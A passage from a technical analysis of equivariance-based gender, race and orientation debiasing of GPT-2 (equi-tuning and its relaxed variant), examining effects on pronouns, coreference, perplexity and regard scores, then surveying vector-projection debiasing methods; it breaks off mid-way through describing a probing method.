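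"May" is the right word, because Basu and colleagues didn't test coreference. The paper they cite here describes a coreference system from 2010, long before anyone built an equivariant version of GPT-2. In their 2023 follow-up, they claim more strongly that the relaxed version avoids issues such as coreference resolution "found in perfectly equivariant models". They didn't test coreference there either, so they seem to have restated a reasonable worry as a finding without an experiment to support it.

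R-EquiGPT2 exempts the same five pronouns when the pair is Black/White or gay/straight, for no clear reason. Swapping "Black" with "White" doesn't change "man" or "he", so a model can make "he" equally likely after "The Black man said that" and "The White man said that" without harming agreement. For these pairs, the exemption removes part of the guarantee without protecting anything.

### Equal words, unequal sentences

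For a context *x* and a next word *w*, R-EquiLM's guarantee is

*P*(*gw* | *gx*) = *P*(*w* | *x*), provided *w* is not exempt

EquiLM satisfies the same equation for every word, and multiplying the next-word probabilities together extends it to whole sentences. In R-EquiLM, a single exempt word prevents this extension. Basu and colleagues say explicitly that R-EquiLM does not guarantee anything about the probability of a whole sentence, because the generated text may contain exempt words.

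In the sample texts, which use the same random seed, EquiGPT2 continues "The straight man was known for" and "The gay man was known for" with exactly the same words. R-EquiGPT2 continues one with "his aggressive attitude towards women" and the other with "playing the guitar in the garage". Both models use the same gay/straight pair and differ only in the exempt pronouns, so the pronouns must be the cause. If "his" is slightly more likely in one context than in the other, the same random draw can select a different word, and the texts diverge from there. These samples show that the sentence-level guarantee is gone, though two samples can't show that the model is biased.

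The guarantee also becomes less useful once a pronoun is in the context. Suppose R-EquiGPT2 has written "The woman said that she was a". The swap turns this into "The man said that she was a", and the guarantee makes "nurse" equally likely after both texts. Most people would care more about the comparison with "The man said that he was a", which the guarantee doesn't cover. Say the original model gives "nurse" probabilities of 0.030 and 0.026 after the two texts with "she", and 0.002 and 0.004 after the corresponding texts with "he". R-EquiGPT2 then gives "nurse" a probability of 0.028 after "The woman said that she was a" and 0.003 after "The man said that he was a", so the stereotype returns through the pronoun.

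The 2023 follow-up concedes that the relaxed models may not generate text equivariantly, but describes them as more computationally efficient. The formula doesn't obviously support the efficiency claim. If the context contains "man", both versions have to run the original model twice. The relaxed version can save work only because its shorter list of pairs leaves more contexts unchanged by the swap, and those contexts need only one run.

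### Probabilities that don't add up to one

R-EquiLM averages some probabilities and copies others, so the total can be wrong. Let *d*(*x*) be the total probability that the original model gives to exempt words after the context *x*. The other words contribute the average of 1 − *d*(*x*) and 1 − *d*(*gx*), and the exempt words contribute *d*(*x*). Together they make

1 + ½[*d*(*x*) − *d*(*gx*)]

This equals one only if the exempt words have the same total probability after both versions of the context. In the four-word example, D has probability 0.30 after A and 0.40 after C, which gives the totals of 0.95 and 1.05.

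A program can still draw words from such a list by dividing every number by the total, and some sampling software does this automatically. Basu and colleagues don't mention the issue. The public code for the follow-up, *Code for "Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models"*, posted by Basu as basusourya, covers only image classification experiments. It therefore doesn't show how the language models handle this issue or how they treat pronouns in the context. The paper's own description is the only guide to the treatment of pronouns.

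In the example, rescaling changes the probability of the neutral word B from 0.30 in both contexts to 0.316 after A and 0.286 after C, so the word-level guarantee fails. Only the ratios between non-exempt words still satisfy the symmetry.

The effect is probably small in most real sentences. In the earlier example, "his" and "her" had a combined probability of 0.43 after "The man lost" and 0.39 after "The woman lost". If we ignore the other exempt pronouns, the totals are 1.02 and 0.98, so rescaling would make a neutral word about 4% more likely after "The woman lost" than after "The man lost".

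A simple way to avoid the problem is to average the total probability of the exempt words, as if they were a single neutral word, and then divide the average among them in the original model's proportions. After "The man lost", "his" would get 0.38 instead of 0.40, the probabilities would add up to one, and neutral words would be exactly as likely as after "The woman lost". Basu and colleagues don't consider this option.

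### Which sentences improve and which get worse

The effects below are derived from the definition, not from experiments, and the probabilities are again invented. "Exact" means an equivariant model whose list pairs man/woman, he/she and father/mother but contains no names and leaves "his", "him" and "her" neutral. "Relaxed" means R-EquiGPT2 with its published gender list, before any rescaling.

| Context | Next word | Original | Exact | Relaxed |
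|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man lost | his | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| John said that | he | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| The doctor said that | he | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The man became a | father | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| The man phoned the woman because he needed advice. The one who needed advice was the | man | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With the exemption, the model again writes "his" for the man after "The man lost" and "he" for John after "John said that", as Basu and colleagues wanted. But some unfairness also returns. In the earlier example, the original model gave the mismatched pronoun a probability of 0.10 after "The woman said that" but only 0.05 after "The man said that". Exact symmetry made both 0.075. R-EquiGPT2 restores the original probabilities, so a mismatch is again twice as likely for the woman.

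The prompt "The doctor said that" shows a larger drawback of the exemption. Suppose the original model gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.10. The exact model gives both 0.25, but R-EquiGPT2 keeps the stereotype in full. It can't treat this prompt differently from the John example, because "he" and "she" are exempt wherever they occur.

The swap in R-EquiGPT2 leaves most text unchanged. If a context contains neither "man" nor "woman", the swap doesn't affect it, and the output is the same as GPT-2's except that "man" and "woman" become equally likely as the next word. R-EquiGPT2 therefore keeps whatever other biases GPT-2 has when completing "She worked as a", "The women worked as" or "My sister is a".

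This would make the standard coreference tests nearly useless for R-EquiGPT2. For example, the WinoBias sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" contains neither "man" nor "woman", so R-EquiGPT2 would choose between the physician and the secretary exactly as GPT-2 does, provided that the researcher's prompt doesn't add either word. Its accuracy and bias gap would be unchanged. Someone could truthfully report that the relaxed method had preserved coreference, even though it had no effect on how the model handled the test sentences.

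With "The man became a", the relaxed model does worse than the exact one. R-EquiGPT2 neither pairs nor exempts "father" and "mother", so they are neutral. Suppose the original model gives "father" a probability of 0.080 after "The man became a" and 0.002 after "The woman became a", and gives "mother" 0.002 and 0.100. After averaging, "father" has 0.041 and "mother" 0.051 in both contexts, so "mother" is now more likely than "father" after "The man became a". "Queen" is also neutral, so it must be as likely after "The man married the" as after "The woman married the".

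The list of five exempt pronouns also omits "himself" and "herself". If the original model gives "himself" a probability of 0.50 after "The man hurt" and 0.01 after "The woman hurt", with the reverse for "herself", R-EquiGPT2 gives each word 0.255 in both contexts. The exemption should prevent errors like "The man hurt herself". This omission is easy to fix because "himself" and "herself" match one to one and could be made a pair.

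The advice example is the most damaging for the coreference argument. The original model correctly gives "man" 0.90 and "woman" 0.10. R-EquiGPT2 swaps the nouns but not the pronoun, so the second context is "The woman phoned the man because he needed advice. The one who needed advice was the". The man still needs the advice, and the model again gives "man" 0.90 and "woman" 0.10. Swapping this output back gives "man" 0.10, so the average for "man" is ½(0.90 + 0.10) = 0.50, and the output no longer identifies who needed advice.

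The exact model gets this right because it also changes "he" to "she". In its swapped text the woman needs the advice, and swapping that answer back leaves "man" at 0.90. The exact model failed on an earlier example with "him" because its pairs leave that word out. The relaxed version also takes "he" and "she" out of the pairs, so it fails on them in the same way. Exempting the pronoun doesn't help here because the model has to produce "man", which isn't exempt.

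If the sentence is about John and Mary, the results are reversed. R-EquiGPT2 has nothing to swap and keeps the original model's answer, while EquiGPT2 changes only the pronoun and ends up at 0.50. Ordinary text probably contains many more named people than people called "the man" or "the woman", so R-EquiGPT2 may well do less damage to coreference overall than EquiGPT2, though mainly because it changes so little.

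### What happens to unlisted words

The 2022 and 2023 papers differ on which lists the user supplies. In the 2022 paper, the user supplies the pairs and the exempt words, and every other word becomes neutral. (The printed formula defines the neutral words by subtracting the neutral words themselves from the vocabulary, evidently a misprint for the exempt words.) In the follow-up, Basu and colleagues have the user supply the pairs and the neutral words, and every other word becomes exempt. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (Baltaji, Basu and Varshney, 2023) also describes the exempt set as every word that doesn't obviously belong in the other two sets.

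The treatment of unlisted words matters because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries and nobody will classify them all by hand. The 2022 rule imposes too much symmetry on a word the user forgets, as it does on "father" and "himself", while the 2023 rule imposes none. "Father" would then keep its original probabilities, but so would "midwife" if the user forgot to list it as neutral, along with any stereotype attached to it. The 2023 rule is safer for producing the right gendered word. The choice of rule makes no difference in the example about advice, since neutral and exempt words both stay unchanged in the context, and "man" ends at 0.50 either way.

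The follow-up also introduces EquizeroLM, a method in which exempt pronouns could cause a new kind of error. Instead of averaging, it extends both the original and the swapped context by a few words, and a classifier rates how positively each result portrays the person. The system keeps the more positive text, swaps it back if it came from the swapped context, and repeats. In the relaxed version, exempt words don't change during the swap back. Suppose the system uses R-EquiGPT2's gender list and keeps the swapped text "The woman said that she was very happy there". Swapping back gives "The man said that she was very happy there", which is grammatical, but "she" no longer refers to the speaker. If he/she were a pair on the list, the swap would correctly produce "he".

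Baltaji and colleagues combine gender, race and sexual orientation in one model, so that it also treats groups such as Black women fairly. They say their methods carry over trivially to the relaxed version, but they tested only the exact one. The relaxed version would need a separate exempt list for each trait, because with one shared list, exempting pronouns to preserve gender agreement would also exempt them from the symmetry between races.

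### Relaxing by degree or by context

Machine learning has other ways to loosen a symmetry, usually under the name of approximate equivariance. A common one is a soft penalty, where training minimises

prediction error + *λ*‖*f*(*gx*) − *g f*(*x*)‖²

The second term measures how far the model *f* departs from exact symmetry. A large *λ* makes the symmetry nearly exact, while *λ* = 0 imposes none. Residual pathway priors, which Finzi, Benton and Wilson introduced in 2021, relax the symmetry through the network's architecture instead. Each layer adds a symmetric part and an unrestricted part, and training favors the symmetric part unless the data provide enough evidence for the other. Baltaji and colleagues mention such work but aim for perfect equivariance.

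R-EquiLM instead imposes the full symmetry on some output words and none on others. A person chooses which, and the method needs no training. Using training data to make that choice is useful when nobody knows how symmetric a problem is, but it is poorly suited to debiasing because the penalty doesn't distinguish stereotypes from grammatical agreement. If "he" follows "The doctor said that" more often than "she" in the training text, breaking the symmetry there reduces prediction error, just as it does for "his" after "The man lost".

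It might still remove more of the stereotype, because a model that ignores agreement makes many more errors than one that ignores who tends to be a doctor. It is hard to guess how well this would work, because Limisiewicz and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, factual gender affected pronouns only slightly more than stereotype did.

A system could also relax the symmetry by context. In the coreference failures above, the swap changes some gendered expressions in a text but not others that refer to the same person. To avoid this, the system could swap and average only when every gendered expression in the context has a partner, and otherwise use the original model's output.

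Suppose he/she is again a pair. "The doctor said that" contains no gendered expression, so "he" and "she" get equal odds, but after "John said that", "he" stays at 0.60 because the name has no partner. The right answer also stays at 0.90 in both advice examples, the one with the man and the woman and the one with John and Mary. "His", "her" and "him" would still need an exemption as output words, but the system could swap them in the context with grammatical rules like those of Demir and colleagues.

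This would require the system to recognise gendered names reliably, and a single name would switch the debiasing off. For example, the model would keep its stereotype about nurses after "John asked the nurse whether". This would happen often, because much news and fiction mentions somebody by name in nearly every paragraph. None of the three papers on equi-tuning tries anything like this approach.

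The "dependent" labels in Demir and colleagues' data come closer to this idea than a word list does. They apply to whole pairs of prompts, so the same word can be subject to the symmetry in one prompt and exempt from it in another. People can make that judgment for a fixed set of prompts, but a system generating text would need to make it automatically for every new context.

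## Text generation experiments with exact and relaxed GPT-2

Basu and colleagues had EquiGPT2 and R-EquiGPT2 write short texts about people from different groups and compared how favourably the texts portrayed each group. They also measured how well each model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text. Neither test requires a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, so they give only indirect evidence of how the symmetry affects coreference.

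### Scoring how a text portrays people

The prompts and scoring method come from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), a study of bias in text that a language model generates freely. They found that sentiment analysis, which rates the overall tone of a text, often missed this bias. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has a positive tone but makes XYZ look bad. They therefore set out to measure regard, which is how positively a text leads people to see the group it mentions.

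Sheng and colleagues wrote five prompts about respect, such as "The man was known for", and five about occupation, such as "The woman worked as". To get training data for a classifier, they had three annotators label each of 360 generated sentences. They replaced the name of the group with "XYZ" so that the annotators' prejudices wouldn't affect the labels. They kept the 302 sentences that a majority had labelled positive, neutral or negative. The annotators agreed reasonably well on these three labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 perfect agreement).

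The classifier is a version of BERT trained on 212 of these sentences. It matched the human label 78% of the time for respect prompts and 79% for occupation prompts. The test set had only 30 sentences, so the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Sheng and colleagues used the classifier on GPT-2's texts and found that, with both kinds of prompt, Black people got more negative texts than White people, and gay people more than straight people. Men got more negative texts than women in the respect task, but women got more in the occupation task, where GPT-2 frequently wrote "prostitute".

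### Smaller gaps, and a biased classifier

Basu and colleagues generated 100 texts of at most 15 tokens for each prompt, or 500 per group and task for each model. They used the same random seeds for every group and reported the results as bar charts. Exact and relaxed GPT-2 both had smaller gaps than the original GPT-2 between men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people.

EquiGPT2 was bound to show a small gap. With the same seed, it generates the same text about a gay man as about a straight man, with one word changed, so a large gap would only have revealed a bug or a problem with the classifier. The result for R-EquiGPT2 is more informative, because its exempt pronouns remove this guarantee for whole sentences and the gaps still shrank. But the prompts favored R-EquiGPT2, since each contains words from its short list of pairs. A prompt like "She worked as" would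 have left GPT-2's bias about occupations in place.

EquiGPT2's charts still show small gaps, which Basu and colleagues attribute to the classifier. For race and sexual orientation they must be right, since the texts differ only in the name of the group. For example, EquiGPT2 wrote that a man was well known for "his love of playing the same-sex couple". The classifier labelled this neutral when the man was straight and negative when he was gay.

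The 2022 paper and its 2023 follow-up together print 15 pairs of texts about a straight man and a gay man from exactly symmetric models. (A few of the later pairs also differ in a small word such as "a".) The classifier labeled the two texts differently in eight pairs. In four, only the text about the straight man was positive, and in three others, only the text about the gay man was negative. In no pair was only the text about the gay man positive or only the text about the straight man negative.

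The same bias presumably affects the scores of GPT-2 and R-EquiGPT2, so the charts probably exaggerate how much worse GPT-2 treats gay people. The gap that remains for EquiGPT2 is a rough measure of this exaggeration, because the true gap there is zero. Basu and colleagues could have avoided most of the problem by changing the group's name back to "XYZ" before scoring, as Sheng and colleagues did for their annotators.

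The regard test also detects pronoun errors poorly. Each prompt mentions a single person, so a pronoun that follows has only one likely antecedent. A text in which the man "was known for her kindness" would probably score as well as one with "his". The exact model for gender should make this mistake often, because its list of pairs leaves out "his" and "her".

Basu and colleagues report no detectable difference in quality between the three models' texts. However, the samples they print all come from the comparison of gay and straight people, where every prompt contains "man" and the swap doesn't change that word. These texts keep GPT-2's preference for "his" over "her" whether or not the gender version does, so they can't show whether the gender version produces good text.

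### Perplexity and the length of the list

The second test used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens *w₁*, …, *w_N*, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*wᵢ* | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 24 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. Basu and colleagues measured perplexity on the test portions of WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, two collections of Wikipedia articles.

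| Trait | Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2 | 23.85 | 28.26 |
| Gender | Relaxed | 23.86 | 28.27 |
| Gender | Exact | 24.82 | 29.59 |
| Race | Relaxed | 23.85 | 28.27 |
| Race | Exact | 23.85 | 28.26 |
| Sexual orientation | Relaxed | 23.86 | 28.27 |
| Sexual orientation | Exact | 23.86 | 28.27 |

Only the exact model for gender differs noticeably from GPT-2. Its perplexity is about 4% higher on WikiText-2 and 5% higher on WikiText-103.

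The figures for race and sexual orientation barely change because each list contains a single pair, Black/White or gay/straight. When neither word is in the context, the output is almost identical to GPT-2's. Even when an article contains "Black", changing it to "White" has little effect on how GPT-2 predicts most of the later words.

The exact model for gender has a longer list, which Basu and colleagues describe as common gender-specific words. In an article about a king, the swap would produce a text about a queen who keeps the king's name and is referred to with "she" in one sentence and "his" in the next. GPT-2 will often predict the rest of the article less well from this muddled context, and these predictions make up half of the average.

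The relaxed model for gender differs from the exact one in two ways. It exempts five pronouns, and it cuts the list of pairs down to man/woman. Basu and colleagues conclude from its low perplexity that the exempt words are important, but this doesn't follow, because the shorter list may explain most of the difference. The exact models for race and sexual orientation have one pair and no exempt words, and their perplexity hardly rises either. An exact gender model with man/woman as its only pair would have separated the two explanations.

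The number in the table for R-EquiGPT2 isn't strictly a perplexity unless Basu and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to one, though the effect of not rescaling is probably tiny.

### What an average over all tokens can hide

A small rise in perplexity can mean slight damage everywhere or serious damage to a few words. On WikiText-2, the exact model for gender loses an average of ln(24.82/23.85) ≈ 0.04 nats of log probability per token. Equi-tuning also limits the loss on any one token to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because it averages the original probability with another, so the result can't be less than half the original.

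Dividing 0.04 by 0.69 gives 0.058, so the model must have become worse at predicting at least 5.8% of the tokens. The true share is larger if the model lost less than the maximum on some of these tokens or improved on others. Pronouns like "he" and "her" probably make up much less than 5.8% of Wikipedia text. If so, the model must also have become worse at predicting other words, as the king example suggests.

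Coreference could also get much worse with little change in perplexity. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text depend on resolving a pronoun correctly, and that averaging halves the model's probability for each of them. The probability of a correct word could then fall from 80% to 40%, but if nothing else changed, perplexity would rise only from 23.85 to about 24.0.

The relaxed model's perplexity rises only slightly, from 23.85 to 23.86, but halving the probability of about one token in 1,700 would produce the same rise. Sentences like the earlier example in which R-EquiGPT2 should fail ("The man phoned the woman because he needed advice. The one who needed advice was the") are surely rarer than that in an encyclopedia, so the model could get every one of them wrong and still have a perplexity of 23.86.

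The exact model for race shows that this happens in practice. It is as likely to write "the Black House" as "the White House", but its perplexity on both collections equals GPT-2's to two decimal places.

### Choosing the more positive text

Averaging equalizes how a model treats two groups but doesn't make that treatment good. For example, if GPT-2 writes negative text about gay men 40% of the time and about straight men 20% of the time (invented numbers), an averaged model will do so about 30% of the time for both. In their 2023 follow-up, Basu and colleagues call this redistribution of negativity undesirable.

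The few texts printed in 2022 show the same pattern, though five per group is far too few to prove anything. GPT-2 produced four negative texts out of five for the gay man and one out of five for the straight man. R-EquiGPT2 produced two for the gay man and three for the straight man. With occupation prompts, Basu and colleagues found that the averaged models produced fewer negative texts than GPT-2, but also fewer positive ones.

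Their alternative is equizero, the method behind EquizeroLM. It keeps the more positive continuation instead of averaging. In this experiment, equizero used the regard classifier to choose between continuations every five tokens, up to 15 tokens. If the scores tied, it kept the continuation to which GPT-2 assigned the higher probability. Equizero compares the same two continuations whichever group the user asks about, so it treats the groups equally. In the charts, both the exact and the relaxed versions had smaller gaps between groups than GPT-2 and more positive scores than the averaged models.

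The higher scores are weak evidence that the texts are better, because the same classifier selected and graded them. Selecting texts by a classifier's scores raises those scores even where the classifier is wrong. In one text it labelled positive, a man was known for "doing more good with himself. However he needed that." Human ratings or a second classifier would have been a fairer test.

The classifier's bias could also influence which continuation equizero selects. The classifier tends to give lower scores to texts containing "gay", so equizero will tend to keep the continuation that GPT-2 wrote for the straight man and use it for both groups. This shared text reflects what GPT-2 associates with straight men more than an even average would. Basu and colleagues report no perplexity for equizero, so its effect on general prediction is unknown.

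### Several traits in one model

A model can treat men and women alike on average, and Black and White people alike on average, and still treat Black women worse than everyone else. To prevent this, the combined model of Baltaji and colleagues applies all three swaps. Each swap can be on or off, so a prompt has eight versions, and exact equi-tuning averages GPT-2's outputs over all of them. This reduced the gaps in regard for single traits and for combinations of traits. The same classifier produced the scores, and Baltaji and colleagues warn that assessing a system for real use would require a better measure.

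Eight runs per word take a lot of computation, and each further trait with two groups would double the number. Baltaji and colleagues therefore also built a version that needs only six runs, two for each trait.

| Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.86 | 28.23 |
| Exact, eight runs | 24.64 | 29.29 |
| Cheaper, six runs | 24.88 | 29.56 |

Oddly, the perplexity of 24.64 for all three traits is lower than the 24.82 Basu and colleagues reported for gender alone. A different list of gender words could explain the difference. Baltaji and colleagues say they took the word sets from the earlier papers, but more than one version may have existed.

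The cheaper version raises perplexity by only another 0.24 on WikiText-2, but its formula suggests that it could do considerable harm to pronouns. It has one part for each trait and averages the three. The part for race works like this:

1. It puts the gender and orientation words in the context into a standard form, for example by changing "woman" to "man".
2. It applies ordinary equi-tuning for race.
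3. In the output, it makes the two words of every gender or orientation pair equally likely.

The part for orientation does the same with the traits' roles swapped. Both parts therefore give "he" and "she" equal probabilities, even after "The man said that", and only the part for gender still distinguishes the two pronouns.

With the invented probabilities used earlier for this prompt, the gender part gives "he" 0.55 and "she" 0.075. If the standard form is "man", the other two parts give each pronoun ½(0.60 + 0.05) = 0.325. The average of the three parts is 0.40 for "he" and 0.24 for "she". The right pronoun is now less than twice as likely as the wrong one, whereas ordinary equi-tuning for gender made it about seven times as likely.

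Coreference resolution gets worse in the same way. If man/woman and he/she are both pairs, exact symmetry leaves "man" at 0.90 in the sentence about who needed advice. In the relaxed version, the parts for race and orientation give "man" and "woman" 0.50 each, so the average for "man" is (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 ≈ 0.63. The right answer is still ahead, but the drop comes from the computational shortcut, since the pairing is correct and exact symmetry does no harm here.

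Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge that the more efficient design can't represent every equivariant function. They call this limitation negligible for large pretrained models, but the evidence they cite comes from image classification.

### How the coreference worry became a finding

None of the three papers reports a coreference score for the exact or relaxed models. The 2022 paper makes its cautious "may affect" claim only in an appendix, and its main text gives convenience as the only reason for exempting the words.

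Basu and colleagues could have used their perplexity results to connect the worry about coreference to some data. Instead, they attribute the exact gender model's higher perplexity to the difficulty of sorting gender words, and they don't mention coreference there.

The follow-up cites the 2022 paper for its stronger wording, "found in", but the only support there is the sentence with "may". The change was probably just careless. Baltaji and colleagues don't mention coreference when they describe the exempt words.

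The claim would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take sentences in which only gender identifies the antecedent, follow each one with a phrase like "The one who needed advice was", and compare the probabilities that GPT-2, EquiGPT2 and R-EquiGPT2 give the right answer. The sentences should include both names and common nouns. If the earlier derivations are right, the exact model will fail mostly on pairs like John and Mary, and the relaxed model on pairs like "the man" and "the woman", so a test with only one kind would make one of the models look better than it is.

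The comparison is only informative if the unmodified GPT-2 does well on these sentences. With 117 million parameters, it may be close to guessing. In that case averaging could barely lower its accuracy, and the comparison would need a larger model.

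## Experiments that remove gender from a model's internal representations

Equi-tuning runs a network as it is and averages the results. Other methods edit the network's internal vectors, which are the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. If researchers can find the part of a vector that carries gender, they can delete it. Basu and colleagues did not check whether imposing their symmetry made the model worse at handling pronouns, but several researchers who edit vectors measured this before and after editing.

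### Deleting one direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector. Their vectors had 300 numbers each and were trained on a large collection of Google News articles. Differences between such vectors often match relationships between words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". It is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", which reflects a gender stereotype.

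They found that a few directions in this space capture much of the gender information, and the difference between "he" and "she" gives a rough version of the main one. Let *u* be a vector of length one that points in the gender direction. To delete gender from a vector *x*, compute

*x′* = *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*

The dot product *x*·*u*, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, measures how far *x* extends in the direction *u*. Subtracting that much of *u* from *x*, an operation called projection, leaves a vector with no gender component.

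Here is an example with invented vectors of two numbers, where the first number is gender and the second stands for everything else.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| he | (1.0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| she | (−1.0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| John | (0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| Mary | (−0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

After the projection, "he" and "she" have the same vector. Suppose a coreference system links a pronoun to the name with the larger dot product. Before the projection, "she" scores 1.05 with "Mary" and −0.75 with "John", so the system chooses Mary. Afterwards both scores are 0.15, so the system has to guess. The projection also removes the unwanted gender association of "nurse", whose scores with "he" and "she" change from −0.2 and 1.0 to 0.4 for both.

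In hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided the damage by projecting only gender-neutral words. If we move "nurse" and leave the other four words alone, "nurse" still scores 0.4 with both pronouns, and "she" still scores 1.05 with "Mary". Their soft version shrinks the gender component instead of deleting it, and balances that against keeping the vectors close to the originals. In both versions, a list determines which words keep their gender component, much as the list of exempt words does in R-EquiLM.

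One of the method's two weaknesses is that stereotypes also remain outside the gender direction. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because the first two words both have female associations. Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that neutral words keep almost the same positions relative to each other after debiasing, so a classifier can still identify which ones used to lean male or female.

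The other weakness matters more for coreference. A fixed vector for "doctor" can't record that the doctor in "the doctor finished her shift" is a woman. Newer language models compute a different vector for each occurrence of a word. The vector for "doctor" can carry factual gender in one sentence and only a stereotype in the next, so a list of words can't separate the two.

### Many projections or one

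*Null It Out* (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection, a method that doesn't need a list of neutral words. The first step is to train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a threshold. The method then deletes the direction the classifier relied on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. The final edit is the product of all the projections, *P* = *P_m* … *P₁P₀*. According to the paper, one round isn't enough because several directions may each capture part of the connection with gender.

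*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) got comparable protection from a single projection, where the earlier experiments had used 35, and disturbed the similarities between other words less. The 35 projections scored better on one test of biased word associations. The number of projections differs because the methods delete different directions. The earlier, iterative method deletes the direction a trained classifier happens to use, while the single projection deletes the direction between the average vector for men and the average vector for women.

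*LEACE* (2023) explains why the second choice is sufficient. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual convex training losses, exactly when both groups have the same average vector. This is partly because a linear classifier computes a weighted sum, and the average of that sum over a group equals its value for the group's average vector. If the two average vectors are equal, the classifier's average output is the same for men and women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank members of the two groups better than chance when their averages are equal.

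Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of all the vectors, and *W* rescales ("whitens") them so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the part that correlates with gender, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*.

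With only two groups, the formula simplifies. Let *δ* be the difference between the two average vectors and *Σ* the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. If *Σ* has an inverse,

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*]

The edit therefore moves every vector along *δ*, by a distance that the fraction determines. Two vectors that differ by a multiple of *δ* become identical. In the two-dimensional example, "he" and "she" differ only in this way, so LEACE would make them identical too.

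LEACE imposes a kind of invariance, since it doesn't swap the output back as equi-tuning does. If the task is to get a pronoun's gender right, LEACE has the same problem as the invariant predictors for which Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on error. But it guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover gender, so the later layers of a network, which aren't linear, may still recover some of it.

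The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this from erasing a trait within each class of a task. Suppose the vectors average +1 for men and −1 for women among professors, and the averages are reversed among nurses. With equal numbers in all four groups, the overall averages for men and women are both zero, so LEACE changes nothing, even though anyone who knows the profession can still use the vectors to tell men from women.

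### Turning up the penalty

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, built soft debiasing into training. They trained small language models of a type older than GPT-2 on three collections of text, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

*λ*‖*NB*‖²

The matrix *N* contains the vectors of the words that should be neutral, and *B* contains the main gender directions, extracted from word pairs such as man/woman. The product of *N* and *B* gives the gender component of each neutral word, so a larger *λ* pushes these components more strongly towards zero.

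For each value of *λ*, they generated a million words of text and counted how often each word occurred near female words and near male ones. A word's bias is the logarithm of the ratio between these two rates, adjusted for how common male and female words are overall. The table gives the average absolute value of this bias, where "near" means within ten words on either side.

| Text | *λ* | Bias | Perplexity |
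|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0 | 0.74 | 62.56 |
| | 0.01 | 0.63 | 62.83 |
| | 1 | 0.84 | 62.63 |
| WikiText-2 | 0 | 0.70 | 67.67 |
| | 0.01 | 0.61 | 67.78 |
| | 1 | 0.74 | 69.56 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0 | 0.51 | 118.01 |
| | 0.5 | 0.34 | 116.19 |
| | 1 | 0.62 | 120.55 |

The middle row for each text shows the setting with the least bias. As the penalty grew, bias fell at first and then rose, ending higher than with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman say that the model becomes unstable and perplexity increases when the penalty is raised past the best setting. They also describe a trade-off between bias and perplexity, which they expect because an unbiased model has to give male and female words equal probability.

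Their results show little trade-off between bias and perplexity. At the settings with the least bias, perplexity rose by less than half a percent on two of the texts and fell on the third. No setting raised perplexity by as much as 3% on any text. On Penn Treebank, the strongest penalty produced more bias than any other setting but barely changed perplexity, so the problem could not have been detected from perplexity alone.

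The benefit also depends on the measure. With a second measure, which considers a much wider context and gives nearby words more weight, average bias fell only on WikiText-2. It rose on the other two texts at every strength of the penalty. Bordia and Bowman prefer to compare each word's bias in the generated text with its bias in the training text, and moderate penalties usually weakened the relationship between the two.

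These results are for models with the penalty applied only to the vectors for input words. When it was also applied to the vectors used to choose the next word, perplexity rose much more, though the paper doesn't report by how much. The experiments didn't test pronoun agreement or coreference.

### Filtering out stereotypes and losing "she"

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) tried to separate gender stereotypes from factual gender inside a network. They used two sizes of BERT and a related model, ELECTRA, which all predict hidden words from the text on both sides.

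They first measured how strongly each profession affects the choice of pronoun. They hid both the profession and the pronoun and took the ratio of the model's probability for "he" to its probability for "she". The profession's relative gender preference is the change in the logarithm of this ratio when only the profession is revealed. For "nurse" in the smaller BERT it was −2.85, so revealing the word divided the odds of "he" by about 17.

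Their probe then looks for the parts of the vectors that carry each signal:

1. Reveal the profession and record how the vector at the hidden pronoun changes. This change should carry the stereotype.
2. Reveal the pronoun instead and record how the vector at the hidden profession changes. This change should carry factual gender.
3. Rotate all the vectors into a new set of coordinates, using the same rotation for both signals.
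4. Learn a weight for each coordinate so that the length of the weighted change predicts the profession's preference in the first case, and the pronoun's gender (−1 for female, 0 for "they", 1 for male) in the second.

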